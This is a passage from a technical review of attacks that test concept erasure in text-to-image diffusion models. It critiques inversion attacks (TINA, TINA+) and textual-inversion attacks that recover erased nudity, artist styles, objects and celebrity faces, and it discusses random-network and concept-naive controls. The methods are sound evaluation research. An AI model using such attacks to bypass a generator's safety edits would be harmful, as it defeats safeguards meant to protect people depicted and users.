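Every average peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is above the group's threshold of 25 decibels. The largest relative distance, for parachutes erased with ESD, is 2.49 in the main text and 2.43 in the supplement. The group concludes that the seeds of erased pictures overlap with those of ordinary ones, and that many edits left the relative distance about the same as in the original model. They also got low distances with a second inversion method and with Flux, a newer image generator with a different architecture.

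The group seems to have squared the distances, which makes them look larger than they are. In their illustration, random seeds average 23,200, the reference set averages 24,900, and the set with a distance of 2.49 averages 25,900. That last set is 2,700 from random seeds and the reference set is 1,700 from them. The ratio is 1.6, which gives roughly 2.5 when squared. If so, the example that scores 43 is only 6.6 times as far from random seeds as the reference set is. Squaring would also explain why the supplement lists distances in the hundreds of thousands between values that are mostly in the low twenty thousands.

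This slightly strengthens the case against the erasure methods, since even the best result was only about 1.6 times the reference distance. But relative distance seems to depend more on the kind of picture than on whether the concept was erased, which is a problem for the measure. In the last column of the table, relative distance for the original model, which still has all six concepts, ranges from 0.52 for tench to 2.17 for parachutes. Erasure usually changes it by less than the gap between those two values.

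### What the likelihood measures

The likelihood calculation is short. For a seed z with k independent standard normal entries, the density is the product of k bell curves, and its negative logarithm is

$$\mathrm{NLL}(z) = \frac{k}{2}\log(2\pi) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_i^2 = \frac{k}{2}\log(2\pi) + \frac{1}{2}\lVert z\rVert^2$$

The first term is a constant, 15,056 for k = 16,384. The second is half the squared length of the seed. In a random seed, each squared entry has mean 1 and variance 2, so the second term has a mean and variance of k/2 = 8,192. A random seed therefore has an NLL of about 23,250, with a standard deviation of about 90, and a length close to 128.

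Rusanovsky and colleagues derive the same distribution in their supplement. They also publish the NLL of two individual seeds, one from a church picture and one from the same picture with its patches shuffled. The lengths and standard deviations below are calculated from the formula, not taken from their paper.

| Seed | NLL | Length | Standard deviations from a typical random seed |
|---|---|---|---|
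| All zeros | 15,056 | 0 | −90.5 |
| Church picture | 23,050 | 126.4 | −2.2 |
| Typical random seed | 23,248 | 128.0 | 0 |
| Shuffled church picture | 23,890 | 132.9 | +7.1 |

The church seed is slightly shorter than average, and about one random seed in 70 is at least as short. The shuffled seed is only 5% longer than the church seed, but seeds have so many dimensions that the chance of a random one being that long is less than one in a hundred billion.

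This likelihood measures only the seed's length. The formula has no term for the model, so a given seed has the same likelihood in the original model, in an erased model and in a model trained only on X-rays. The model affects the result only by influencing which seed the inversion finds. The formula also ignores the seed's direction, which largely determines the picture. Shuffling the church seed's 16,384 numbers would leave its likelihood unchanged, but the church would almost certainly disappear.

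Rusanovsky and colleagues rescaled one random seed to five lengths and used each with the prompt "cat". They report that the all-zero seed has the highest likelihood but generates a poor image, because such inputs almost never occurred in training. They therefore use likelihood only as a relative score.

That is sensible, but relative distance is also ambiguous. It counts both overly short and overly long seeds as far from random, even though short seeds have a higher density. A large value therefore does not necessarily mean that the concept's seeds are unlikely in the sense of the hypothesis.

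### The chance of drawing a church

Density describes a single point. The chance of getting a church from a random seed depends on how many seeds lead to churches. If G is the whole sampling process for a given model and prompt, and p is the density of seeds, the chance is

$$P(\text{church}) = \int_{\{z\,:\,G(z)\ \text{shows a church}\}} p(z)\,dz$$

Inversion finds one point in this region, but it doesn't show whether the region covers half of all seeds or almost none.

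In any model, a random seed has a negligible chance of producing one particular picture. Suppose, generously, that every seed with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the church seed would reproduce the same photograph. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors with the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones.) The probability that a random seed would be that similar is below 1 in 10^1,000. The same is true of any specific photograph in the original model, so a low chance of redrawing it can't be a sign of forgetting. A "reasonable likelihood" standard only makes sense for the concept as a whole.

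Generating images and counting those that show the concept gives an estimate of how likely a model is to draw it. Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Attacks*, generated 1,500 images from each erased model, using random seeds and prompts that named the concept. A classifier had "church" among its top five guesses for 85.9% of the images after erasure with UCE, but only 7.0% after RECE. A seed with an NLL of 23,050 would have that same NLL in both models, although the UCE model draws churches 12 times as often.

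The nudity results allow a rougher comparison between the two measures. Rusanovsky and colleagues report relative distances of 1.37 for the original model, 1.37 for UCE and 1.45 for ESD. With prompts that asked for nudity, Zhu measured nudity rates of 88.2%, 16.4% and 9.8% for the same three. The papers may have used different copies of the erased models, and the rates depend on the prompts. Still, ESD cut the nudity rate by almost nine-tenths, while relative distance rose by only 6%.

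Counting images also can't rule out a low rate, since the true rate could be as high as about 0.2% even if none of 1,500 images shows the concept. Zhu's rates apply only to prompts that name the concept. With null text, even the original model would presumably draw a church only occasionally, so an evaluator would need many more images to detect a change.

Zhu also estimated how much steering each model's sampling needs before the model draws the concept. In all 18 comparisons between two erasure methods for the same concept, the model that needed more steering drew the concept less often from random seeds. This measure depends directly on the model, unlike the likelihood of a seed. But the steering uses image classifiers that recognise the concept, so the steering itself adds some information about the concept.

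### Many seeds for one picture

Many seeds might be better evidence about probability than one, so Rusanovsky and colleagues looked for different seeds that reproduce the same picture. They began with an unrelated photograph, such as one from COCO, and found a latent that the decoder turns into that photograph. They then adjusted this latent over 3,000 steps until the decoder produced the target picture, and inverted the result into a seed. Different starting photographs led to different seeds.

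They did this for five pictures of each concept, with at least ten seeds per picture. For one picture of a garbage truck, in a model from which ESD had erased garbage trucks, they found 1,000 seeds and suspect that there are more. The average cosine similarity between these seeds was 0.29 (a distance of 0.71), and no two had a similarity above 0.44.

This means that blocking a picture's seed won't erase the picture, because other seeds will also produce it. The group goes further and suggests that fully erasing a concept may be intractable, because so many latents can generate it.

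However, most of the variety probably comes from the decoder, which ESD leaves unchanged. The decoder turns many different latents into nearly the same image, so the search can find different latents for the same picture before the denoising network is involved. The denoising network then has to invert and regenerate each latent, which is the same task as before with a different input.

The seeds are also more alike than the word "distant" suggests. Two independent random seeds of this size have an average similarity of 0, with a standard deviation of 0.008. The garbage-truck seeds average 0.29, about 37 standard deviations above chance, and what they share is probably an encoding of the truck.

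A thousand seeds don't make the picture likely either. If each were surrounded by a region as large as the one imagined for the church, the chance of landing in any of those regions would still be below 1 in 10^997.

The quality was also lower. Average PSNR was about 23 decibels for churches and Van Gogh and about 24 for garbage trucks, all below the group's threshold, but it stayed above 27 for the other three concepts. The largest relative distance in this experiment was 6.57, for Van Gogh erased with ESD, compared with 4.89 in the original model. This is one of the clearer signs in the paper that an edit moved the concept's seeds, although taking square roots reduces the two figures to 2.6 and 2.2.

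### Ordinary photographs as the reference

Comparison with the COCO pictures shows only whether a model's church seeds are unusual relative to its seeds for other photographs, not whether the model remembers churches. To learn whether a model needs knowledge of churches to produce such seeds, one would have to invert the same church pictures with a concept-naive model, i.e. one that works normally but has never seen a church.

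There is little reason to assume, as the hypothesis does, that such a model would give church pictures unlikely seeds. A photograph of a church consists largely of sky, stone, grass and straight edges, which the model would have learned from other pictures. If its church seeds were also about 126 long, we could not use the erased model's likely seed to judge whether it remembers churches.

An erased concept's seeds can be as likely as those of ordinary photographs and still be very unlikely, because the photographs' inverted seeds are not typical random seeds either. After a method called EraseDiff had removed nudity from the model, the seeds inverted from COCO photographs had an average NLL of about 24,900. That is 18 standard deviations above a typical random seed, so the sampler would practically never draw one of them.

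A seed's length can also depend on the picture's texture, since inverted seeds are smoother and closer to zero where the picture is plain. In SDXL, Staniszewski and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.87 for the entries in plain areas and 0.96 elsewhere, compared with 1 for random noise. If Stable Diffusion 1.4 behaved the same way, a picture of nothing but sky would have an NLL about 1,350 lower than one full of detail. That difference is larger than the gap between the church and its shuffled version.

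A seed's likelihood also depends partly on a setting of the attack, the number of refinements used in inversion. Rusanovsky and colleagues used ReNoise (Garibi, Patashnik and colleagues, 2024), a method designed to improve on DDIM inversion by repeatedly refining the estimate at each step. With more refinements, the NLL of the seeds fell by roughly 2,000 for several models, or more than 20 standard deviations. Going from five refinements to ten also reduced the PSNR for one church picture from 26.3 to 16.9 decibels. Rusanovsky and colleagues chose five because it combined good reconstructions with usable likelihoods, which is a reasonable choice for inverting pictures.

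ReNoise can also adjust the predicted noise so that its statistics are closer to those of random noise. Garibi and colleagues added this step because it makes inverted pictures easier to edit. Rusanovsky and colleagues do not say whether they used it. If they did, some of the resemblance to random seeds may come from the inversion method.

Checking seed length can expose an untrained network, whose inverted seeds Xiang and colleagues found to be far too short. But a capable model that had never learned about churches would probably pass this check.

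### The shuffled church

Rusanovsky and colleagues consider the objection that inversion is too powerful for this purpose because it might reproduce anything. To test this, they cut a church picture into small patches (8 × 8) and shuffled them. They inverted the shuffled picture with a model from which the concept of a church had been erased, regenerated it from the seed, and moved the patches back to their original places.

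The reconstruction was poor, matching the shuffled picture with a PSNR of only 15 decibels. That is a typical error of 18% of the full brightness range, compared with 6% at 25 decibels. A classifier's score for "church" fell from 0.99 on the original picture to about 0.0001 on the reassembled one, while CLIP similarity to the word "church" fell only from 0.32 to 0.29.

The high CLIP score worries the group because it suggests that a model can generalise even to a scrambled picture and may keep associations with the erased concept in the process. But they argue that inversion is not too powerful for the task, since their test gave "coherent results". The shuffled picture had a less likely seed than the original (23,890 against 23,050) and a much worse reconstruction.

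The CLIP score is weak evidence of an association with churches, because the experimenters knew where each patch belonged and restored the layout themselves. The model only had to preserve enough colour and shading within the patches for the reassembled picture to look somewhat like a church.

The reply answers the strongest version of the objection. Inversion with this model and these settings does not copy every possible image, so a PSNR of 28 or 29 decibels for church photographs reflects something about how the model handles natural pictures.

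It is less clear which part of the system failed on the shuffled picture. The encoder and decoder also learned from natural images, and they, rather than the denoising network, may have lost much of the detail. Encoding and decoding the shuffled picture without any denoising would have shown how much detail they lost.

The likelihood half of the reply is weaker than the reconstruction half. The shuffled seed's NLL is about 640 away from that of a typical random seed. For the unshuffled church pictures, the square roots of the distances in the supplement give comparable figures of about 590 to 750 across the seven erased models. On that scale, the shuffled church is no more unusual than the churches the models are supposed to remember.

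A second example in the supplement has the same weakness. The group generated an image from an extremely unlikely seed, with an NLL of about 80 million and roughly 100 times the normal length. Inverting that image gave a new seed with an NLL of about 24,000, well within the range for ordinary photographs. Only the PSNR, 19.6 decibels, showed that something was wrong. The group acknowledges that when a reconstruction differs from its source, the likelihood describes the reconstruction instead. In both examples, the main reason to reject the bad case is its poor reconstruction, although likelihood was supposed to make up for the weakness of reconstruction as evidence.

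Another problem with shuffling is that it destroys the ordinary structure of a photograph, such as continuous edges and smooth skies, along with the church. A single shuffled picture therefore can't test the most important objection, that a model can reproduce natural photographs of things it has never learned about. Testing that would require an intact photograph and a model that lacks only the concept.

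## What happens when the same attack is run on a network that has learned nothing?

A random network has the generator's architecture but untrained weights, so it hasn't learned the erased concept or any other. If an attack makes such a network output a Van Gogh, the image must have come from the seed. Xiang and colleagues ran this control on their own attack, TINA, about five months after they published it, and the attack often succeeded.

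### Inversion without a prompt

Xiang and colleagues presented TINA (Text-free INversion Attack) at CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference. They argue that most erasure methods only cut the link between words and pictures. A prompt that names the concept would trigger the edit, so TINA uses null text both to compute the seed and to generate the image from it.

Ordinary DDIM inversion is too imprecise for this, in their view, because its approximation errors build up from step to step. TINA instead looks for latents that satisfy the sampling equation exactly:

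$$z_t = C_1(t)\,z_{t-1} + C_2(t)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing)$$

Here C₁ and C₂ are numbers fixed by the noise schedule, and ∅ is the null text. TINA starts from the ordinary estimate and adjusts it 25 times at each of 50 steps to shrink the squared difference between the two sides of the equation. The erased model then generates an image from the final seed, and a classifier checks whether the image contains the concept.

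Against eight erasure methods, TINA's success rate ranged from 71% to 98% for nudity, averaging 83.4%, and from 44% to 80% for Van Gogh's style, averaging 69.5%. For tench, tested on five methods, it ranged from 68% to 78%. The gap between TINA and text-based attacks was widest for the methods that best resisted text-based attacks. Against Scissorhands and STEREO, no text-based attack recovered the tench in more than 6% of cases, while TINA succeeded in 78% and 72%. Xiang and colleagues concluded that current methods "merely obscure concepts" and leave the visual knowledge in place.

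Xiang and colleagues also showed that the extra optimisation matters. On the ESD model for tench, they got a rate of 30% with ordinary inversion guided by the prompt, 46% with too few rounds of adjustment, and 70% with the full procedure. They took this as a sign that TINA traces the model's hidden pathway to the concept more accurately. But a more accurate inversion would also copy the source picture more accurately, which would raise the rate whether or not the model remembered anything.

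### The same attack with random weights

In *TINA+*, from August 2026, Xiang and colleagues gave the denoising network random weights and attacked it with 50 target pictures in Van Gogh's style and 50 of Taylor Swift. The table gives the percentage of outputs in which the classifier detected the concept. The last two rows show modified versions of TINA, explained below.

| Attack on the random network | Van Gogh | Taylor Swift |
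|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inversion, null text | 48 | 86 |
| TINA | 60 | 88 |
| TINA with a changed starting point | 28 | 60 |
| TINA+ | 0 | 0 |

Every success on a random network is a false positive, because the network has no pathway to the concept for the attack to find. Optimisation still raised the success rate for Van Gogh from 48% to 60%, so at least part of its benefit must come from copying the attacker's input more closely.

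A seed can carry a style, even though a style is less tangible than a face. *Training-Free Sketch-Guided Diffusion with Latent Optimization* (2024) gives an example from a working generator, in which a seed computed from a sketch produced a sketch-like picture even when the prompt specified a photo.

TINA's copies were imperfect, scoring 0.361 for Van Gogh and 0.245 for Taylor Swift on LPIPS, a measure of visual difference that is 0 for identical pictures. They still counted as successful attacks because they were close enough for the classifiers to recognize the concept.

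### What is left of the published rates

For Van Gogh, TINA's rate on the random network can be subtracted directly from its rates on erased models, because both are available. The table also includes UnlearnDiffAtk, a text-based attack that adds a few optimised word pieces to the prompt. FMN (Forget-Me-Not), AC (Ablating Concepts), MACE and SPM are further erasure methods, as is AdvUnlearn, which trains against adversarial prompts.

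| Erased model | UnlearnDiffAtk (%) | TINA (%) | TINA minus random network (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 32 | 70 | 10 |
| FMN | 56 | 72 | 12 |
| AC | 77 | 74 | 14 |
| MACE | 56 | 72 | 12 |
| SPM | 88 | 80 | 20 |
| RECE | 64 | 74 | 14 |
| AdvUnlearn | 2 | 70 | 10 |
| STEREO | 0 | 44 | −16 |

On average, 9.5 of the original 69.5 points remain. Each rate is based on 50 pictures, so the standard error of a difference is roughly 9 points if the two sets of results are independent, and only SPM's 20-point difference is clearly distinguishable from chance. Both sets probably used the same target pictures. If so, comparing the results picture by picture would be more precise and would show whether the erased models succeeded on pictures that the random network failed to copy.

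The STEREO result damages the original argument most. The TINA paper treated the 44% as a sign that a substantial part of the visual knowledge survives even in the hardest case, but a network with no knowledge scores 60%.

The subtraction does not show that the erased models have forgotten Van Gogh. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded more often than TINA on SPM and AC, and for style it adds only three word pieces, or about 47 bits. That is far too little to depict a painting, so those successes are much better evidence that the knowledge survived. On AdvUnlearn, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded only 2% of the time, but textual inversion reached 44%. STEREO was the only method for which the case for surviving knowledge rested largely on TINA, because no text-based attack on it exceeded 4%.

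The classifier may also limit how high any attack can score, which would make the differences in scores smaller. Neither paper reports how often it recognises Van Gogh in the target pictures, and style classifiers can be strict. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran a similar 129-artist classifier on the original model's Monet pictures, and only 47% passed. If 80% of the Van Gogh targets pass, an attack that reproduced them perfectly would score 80%, and the random network reaches three-quarters of that.

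TINA has no published rate on a model with Taylor Swift erased. The random network scored 88%, so an erased model could have exceeded this control by at most 12 points. There is no random-network rate for nudity or objects, so nobody can say how much of the 83.4% or the tench results would remain after accounting for the control.

### Why random networks can copy

A network with random weights seems to behave much like one that always predicts zero noise, where the seed is just a faint copy of the picture. Xiang and colleagues noticed the symptom, which was that the latents became far too small as the inversion went on, and based their remedy on it.

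They call the squared length of a latent its energy. A properly noised picture is a mixture of the clean latent z₀ and random noise, so its expected energy is a mixture too. With D numbers in the latent,

$$m_t = \bar\alpha_t\,\lVert z_0\rVert^2 + (1-\bar\alpha_t)\,D$$

because random noise has an average energy of D and its overlap with the picture averages zero. The energy of individual noised pictures varies around m_t with variance

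$$v_t = 2(1-\bar\alpha_t)\,\big[(1-\bar\alpha_t)D + 2\bar\alpha_t\lVert z_0\rVert^2\big]$$

where the first term in the brackets comes from the length of the noise and the other from its overlap with the picture. The energy score is then the number of standard deviations by which a latent misses the expected value:

$$r_t = \frac{\lVert z_t\rVert^2 - m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}}$$

These formulas show how badly a network that predicts nothing would do. The table assumes a clean latent with an energy of 16,384, the same as random noise with the same dimensions, so the expected energy is 16,384 at every step. The values are calculated from the formulas, not taken from the paper.

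| ᾱ | Energy if the network predicts zero | Standard deviation | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 14,746 | 79 | −21 |
| 0.5 | 8,192 | 157 | −52 |
| 0.1 | 1,638 | 180 | −82 |
| 0.0047 (last step) | 77 | 181 | −90 |

Xiang and colleagues found the same pattern. The score fell quickly to extreme negative values on the random network but stayed in a moderate range on the original model.

### How TINA+ stops the copying

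TINA+ adds a penalty to the quantity that TINA minimises at each step:

$$L_{\text{energy}} = \max(0,\; -r_t - 10)^2$$

The penalty is zero unless the energy falls more than ten standard deviations below its expected value. At the last step, this means the penalty is zero for any seed longer than about 121, compared with a typical random seed length of 128. The penalty never applies to a latent with too much energy. Xiang and colleagues chose this form because the random network's paths failed by having too little energy, and they did not want to disturb otherwise plausible paths.

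On a random network, the penalty conflicts with the exact sampling equation. The equation leads to a tiny latent, while the penalty favours a much longer one, so the optimiser solves the equation less accurately and sampling no longer retraces the path. The network also can't remove the added length later. If it predicts almost no noise, sampling mostly multiplies the seed by about 15, so a seed of normal length becomes a latent far outside the range the decoder can turn into a picture.

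TINA+ also starts the inversion later. It replaces the first five of the 50 steps with fresh random noise added to the picture, which brings ᾱ to about 0.9. Staniszewski and colleagues had proposed this substitution in 2024 to make inverted seeds easier to manipulate. Xiang and colleagues adopted it because the earliest steps are numerically fragile.

The new starting point probably makes the test harder in another way. Fresh noise did not come from the network's own predictions, so it does not cancel during sampling as they do, and the network has to detect and remove it. A network that predicts zero would return the picture with noise a third as strong as the picture. This would explain why changing the starting point alone cut false positives from 60% to 28% for Van Gogh and from 88% to 60% for Taylor Swift.

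With both changes, the false positives fell to zero for both concepts. The rates on erased models stayed high, averaging 91.7% for nudity and 66.8% for Van Gogh. For objects, the averages were 89.5% for churches, 88.5% for parachutes, 79.3% for garbage trucks and 75.0% for tench.

TINA+'s nudity average is higher than TINA's 83.4%, but the two are not quite comparable because TINA used 142 target pictures, while the percentages published for TINA+ fit a set of 118. The Van Gogh average hardly changed, from 69.5% to 66.8%, which suggests that the new rules rarely hindered the attack on erased models.

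### What a model needs in order to pass

If we subtract the new control, the full 66.8% for Van Gogh counts as evidence of memory, compared with 9.5 points before. But the erased models produce Van Goghs at almost the same rate as they did under TINA. The difference grew because the control no longer succeeds, so the value of the result depends on why the control fails.

The energy score depends only on the overall size of the latent, so lacking Van Gogh in particular is not why the network fails. At the last step, the score is essentially the seed-length check behind the likelihood argument. A network that ignores its input and always outputs the same fixed pattern of noise, with the right average strength, has also learned nothing, but it satisfies the energy rule and copies perfectly. Inverting a picture with this network gives exactly a noised picture with a normal energy, and sampling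 subtracts the pattern and returns the original.

That network would fail with the changed starting point, because the fixed pattern does not match the fresh noise. So this part of TINA+ tests something a model has to learn. But the noise is light, and general knowledge of stone, sky and edges may be enough to remove the noise from a picture of a church.

A random network lacks both this general skill and the concept, so the control cannot separate the two. An erased model has the skill, since it still draws everything the developer did not erase. When it passes and a random network fails, the skill alone may explain the difference. A model that never learned the concept could have that skill too. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023) found in *Discovery and Expansion of New Domains within Diffusion Models* that a model trained only on dog faces could redraw churches about as accurately as dogs,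 from seeds of nearly the same length.

The remedy also had an easy test. Xiang and colleagues designed a penalty against the failure they had seen in random networks, then measured false positives on random networks again. A fairer test would include networks that copy in some other way, such as those trained only briefly or only on textures.

They also considered leaving TINA unchanged and using the energy score to reject any result with an implausible path. They decided against it because the attack would still return a recognisable false picture. Rejection would still help in judging evidence, because it would show how many of TINA's successes on each erased model came from implausible paths. The published energy curves cover only the original model and the random network.

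A more useful control was close at hand. For the TINA paper, Xiang and colleagues wanted to repeat the tench experiment on PixArt, a generator with a different architecture. They found that PixArt could not draw a tench even before any erasure, and switched to parachutes. Running TINA on the unedited PixArt with pictures of tench would have tested whether a capable model can redraw a fish that it cannot draw on request. (PixArt may have seen tench without learning the name, so it would not have been a perfect concept-naive model.)

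### Where STEREO lowers the rate

Some results in *TINA+* suggest that the attack responds to what an edit has changed. For celebrities, Xiang and colleagues kept only target pictures in which the face detector recognised the person, so the input-only baseline is 100%. They then ran TINA+ on models edited with ESD and with STEREO.

| Erased person | ESD (%) | STEREO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor Swift | 96 | 94 |
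| Elon Musk | 98 | 46 |
| Adam Lambert | 94 | 64 |

If inversion copied everything equally well, STEREO would not make this much difference, and its effect would not be limited to Musk and Lambert while sparing Swift. There is a similar drop for Van Gogh, to 46% with STEREO compared with 60% to 74% with the other methods. Xiang and colleagues observed that outputs in the earlier paper's failed cases kept the painting's composition but lost its brushwork and colours. They suggest that STEREO's training against adversarial prompts also disturbs the model's internal representation of the style.

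So a deep enough edit can lower the rate, which makes a high rate somewhat more informative than it would be if nothing could lower it. But general damage to the model could also cause the drop. If the STEREO model for Musk also redraws other men's faces badly, it has lost some of its ability to draw faces, and the 46% is weak evidence about Musk in particular. The missing comparison is the same inversion on the same edited model with pictures of people who were not erased.

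### Targets that the original model drew

All the target pictures in both papers came from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model from which the erased models were made. This favours the attack, because the original model could generate every target and an erased model shares most of its weights with the original. If the edit mainly affects how the model responds to certain prompts, its predictions under null text will still suit these pictures. Those predictions may suit photographs less well, because photographs contain details that the original model never generates.

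Photographs would make the test more demanding and more informative. An evaluator could use photographs of a building or product that did not exist when the model's training data was collected. If the erased model redraws those as well as it redraws churches, its success with churches does not require any memory of churches. Photographs would also allow a fair comparison with concept-naive models. Pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 would put a model from another family at a disadvantage, and its failures might then look like missing knowledge of the concept.

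The encoder and decoder lose some detail, so each set of photographs would need its own baseline. To get it, the evaluator would encode and decode the photographs without inversion, then run the classifier on the results.

### Clusters inside the network

Both papers also offer evidence from inside the erased models. Xiang and colleagues took 50 seeds that TINA had computed for each of four concepts (tench, church, parachute and garbage truck), using the ESD model for that concept. They plotted the seeds with t-SNE, a method that draws complex data as a flat map with similar items close together, and the four concepts were mixed together. When they fed the seeds into the networks and plotted the activations in a middle layer, each concept formed a separate cluster.

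*TINA* says this confirms that the forbidden knowledge persists and that the attack activates it. In *TINA+*, Xiang and colleagues repeated the analysis with new seeds and claim only that the clusters are consistent with the attack activating leftover representations of the concepts. The weaker wording is right, and there is still a serious alternative explanation for the clusters.

Each concept's seeds went through a different network. For example, the tench seeds went through the model with tench erased, and the church seeds through the model with churches erased. Four separately edited networks can have different average activations even when given the same picture, so the clusters may reflect the four networks, the four concepts or both. Running all 200 seeds through one network would settle this.

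Even in a single network, clusters would be weak evidence of memory. Pictures of fish, churches, parachutes and trucks differ in shape, texture and background, so any network that can process pictures will probably respond to them differently. The seeds must already contain those differences, because with null text nothing else determines which picture the sampler produces. The map of the seeds looks mixed only because t-SNE did not find the differences. Zhu and colleagues separated the seeds of churches from those of dogs with 99% accuracy, using a simple linear classifier and a model that had never trained on churches.

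Shi and colleagues used better controls in their study of activations. They computed a direction from the original model's response to a concept and added it to the erased model's activations during generation. With one of their two rules for choosing layers, this brought the concept back in 40% of test images on average. They also tried directions of the same size taken from a different concept, which worked in 4% of images, and random directions, which worked in 2%. The effect was therefore specific to the concept, but they note that the direction itself brings in information from the original model and that how much is left in the erased model is unresolved.

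The clustering experiment lacks such a comparison. It needs a concept-naive model, with seeds computed from the same pictures and activations plotted the same way. If the tench still form their own cluster in a network that never learned about tench, the clusters in the erased models show only that those networks can distinguish fish from churches.

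## What can a capable model do with a concept it was never trained on?

A concept-naive model is a fairer comparison than a random network because it generates good images and lacks only the concept. If an attack makes an erased model produce a Van Gogh and works equally well on a concept-naive model, we don't need memory of Van Gogh to explain the result.

A model never trained on the concept is also the target under the retraining standard for unlearning, which *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026) adopts as its formal aim. An attack that works on such a model would work on a perfectly unlearned one, so its success on an edited model is not evidence that the edit was faulty.

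Evaluators rarely have a model that was never trained on the erased concept, because retraining a large generator from scratch is expensive. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) gives this expense as the reason most erasure methods edit an existing model instead. However, one group did train a model without the concept of painting.

### A generator trained without art

Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) asked in *Opt-In Art* whether a model has to see paintings before it can learn an artist's style. They started from a large collection of captioned photographs. One filter removed images whose captions contained words such as "painting", "mosaic" or "logo", and a second used CLIP to remove images that looked like art. This left 9.11 million pictures.

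The filtering missed some art. One of the researchers checked a random sample of 10,000 filtered images by hand and found art in 71 (0.71%), compared with 315 in a sample from before filtering. The 71 included 38 sculptures, 12 logos, 12 pieces of installation art and three drawings, but no paintings. At that rate, the full training set contains about 65,000 images with art, which is very few compared with the more than 191 million that the group estimates were in Stable Diffusion 1.4's training data. The full set could still contain as many as 2,700 paintings, even though the sample had none.

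The group trained the encoder, decoder and denoising network from scratch. They also replaced the text encoder, which turns a prompt into numbers. Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder, which may contain visual knowledge of art. The art-free model uses BERT, which was trained only on text, so it may associate Van Gogh with sunflowers without ever having processed an image of either.

Training the art-free model took 11,432 hours on A100 processors, compared with 150,000 for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The model is competitive on photographs like those in its training set but weaker elsewhere. On COCO pictures, its FID was 23.60, compared with 12.54 for Stable Diffusion. FID measures how far generated images differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better.

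Ren and colleagues then taught the model 17 artists' styles, one at a time, using 9 to 50 paintings for each. They used an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and trained it for 1,000 steps while keeping the original weights fixed. One training objective tied the style to a new word in the prompt. Another kept the model's predictions unchanged when that word was absent. Without the second objective, the adapter learned the styles much less well.

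The adapted model imitated the artists well. It averaged 0.34 on a style score that compares generated images with an artist's real paintings, while Stable Diffusion prompted with the artist's name averaged 0.22. About three-quarters of participants in a user study also preferred the adapted model's style. The painter Alan Kenny, whose style the model learned from 11 works, found the compositions weak but said of the images, "I see me in them, yes, very strongly".

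A model with almost no experience of art can learn a style from about 20 paintings if the training is allowed to add weights. If an attacker fine-tunes an erased model on a similar number of Van Gogh paintings and it then produces images in his style, that is very little evidence about what the model remembered.

### The same reference picture in two models

Ren and colleagues also tested StyleAligned, which uses attention to share features between a reference picture and the new image during generation, without changing any weights. It scored 0.47 for style with Stable Diffusion and 0.22 with the art-free model.

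The method supplied the same kind of evidence to both models, so the gap of 0.25 must come from the models. Tests of erased models usually lack this comparison. An evaluator who saw only the 0.47 could not tell how much of the style came from the reference picture and how much from what Stable Diffusion had already learned about painting.

A smaller comparison, with five artists, shows how much the answer depends on the method. StyleID is another method that needs no training.

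| Method | Style score, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Style score, art-free model |
|---|---|---|
| StyleAligned, one reference picture | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| StyleID, one reference picture | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Adapter, about 15 paintings per artist | 0.21 | 0.35 |

The first two methods depend heavily on what the model has already learned about art. The adapter does not, and it even scored higher on the model that hadn't learned about art, though viewers in the user study rated the two adapted models about equally. A successful attack is therefore decent evidence that the model had already learned about art if the attack resembles StyleAligned, but hardly any evidence if it resembles the adapter.

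However, differences other than knowledge about art could also contribute to the gap between the models. Stable Diffusion was trained on about 600 million images and has a different text encoder, and it may be better at using reference pictures of any kind. Testing StyleAligned with a photographic look that both models know, such as fog or harsh flash, would show how much of the gap comes from general ability.

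The art-free model also lacks far more than an erased model does. A developer who removes Van Gogh leaves Monet, Munch and thousands of other painters, and the model could use their styles to imitate Van Gogh from a reference. The ideal control would be trained on all of those painters but no Van Gogh, and it would probably score between 0.22 and 0.47.

### Teaching a frozen model a new word

Textual inversion also learns from example pictures, but it leaves every weight alone and adjusts only the numbers that represent one artificial word. For a frozen model with weights θ, it looks for the word vector v that best helps the model predict the noise in noised versions of the examples:

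$$v_* = \arg\min_v\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, v, t)\rVert^2$$

Its inventors designed it so that people could teach a generator about their own objects, such as a particular toy or mug.

In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024) tried the attack, which they called Concept Inversion, on seven erasure methods. They used 6 example images for a style, 30 for an object and 25 for a face. For four of the methods, the table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the object or person, first with a plain prompt and then with the learned word.

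| Model | Ten objects, average | Golf ball | Tench | Two film stars, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, plain prompt only | 77.9 | 96.2 | 79.6 | 90.9 |
| ESD | 0.2 / 60.1 | 0.0 / 28.6 | 0.3 / 59.7 | 0.4 / 60.7 |
| UCE | 2.9 / 59.4 | 0.2 / 18.6 | 0.0 / 20.6 | 0.0 / 62.3 |
| Negative prompt | 28.6 / 76.2 | 45.2 / 88.4 | 27.6 / 72.6 | 44.7 / 73.2 |
| SLD-Medium | 23.0 / 79.5 | 60.2 / 98.8 | 20.6 / 75.4 | 5.0 / 72.3 |

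For styles, people rated on a five-point scale how confident they were that an image matched an artist's real work. The average across the seven methods rose from 1.31 to 3.85. Pham and colleagues conclude that the methods filter the input without removing the concept from the model.

The last two rows are a positive control because negative prompting and SLD (Safe Latent Diffusion) steer sampling without changing the weights, so these models certainly still have the concepts. With a version of the attack adapted to each method, the learned words brought the object rates back to about the original model's 77.9%. For ESD and UCE, which change the weights, the learned words brought the average to only about 60%.

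The golf ball results are more informative. An attack with 30 pictures succeeded 88.4% and 98.8% of the time when the weights were intact, but only 18.6% of the time on UCE. If the pictures alone were enough to teach any capable model what a golf ball looks like, the attack should have succeeded more often on UCE, which draws other things well. This suggests that textual inversion depends on what the weights contain, and that UCE damaged something specific to golf balls, or at least the model's ability to reach it through a word.

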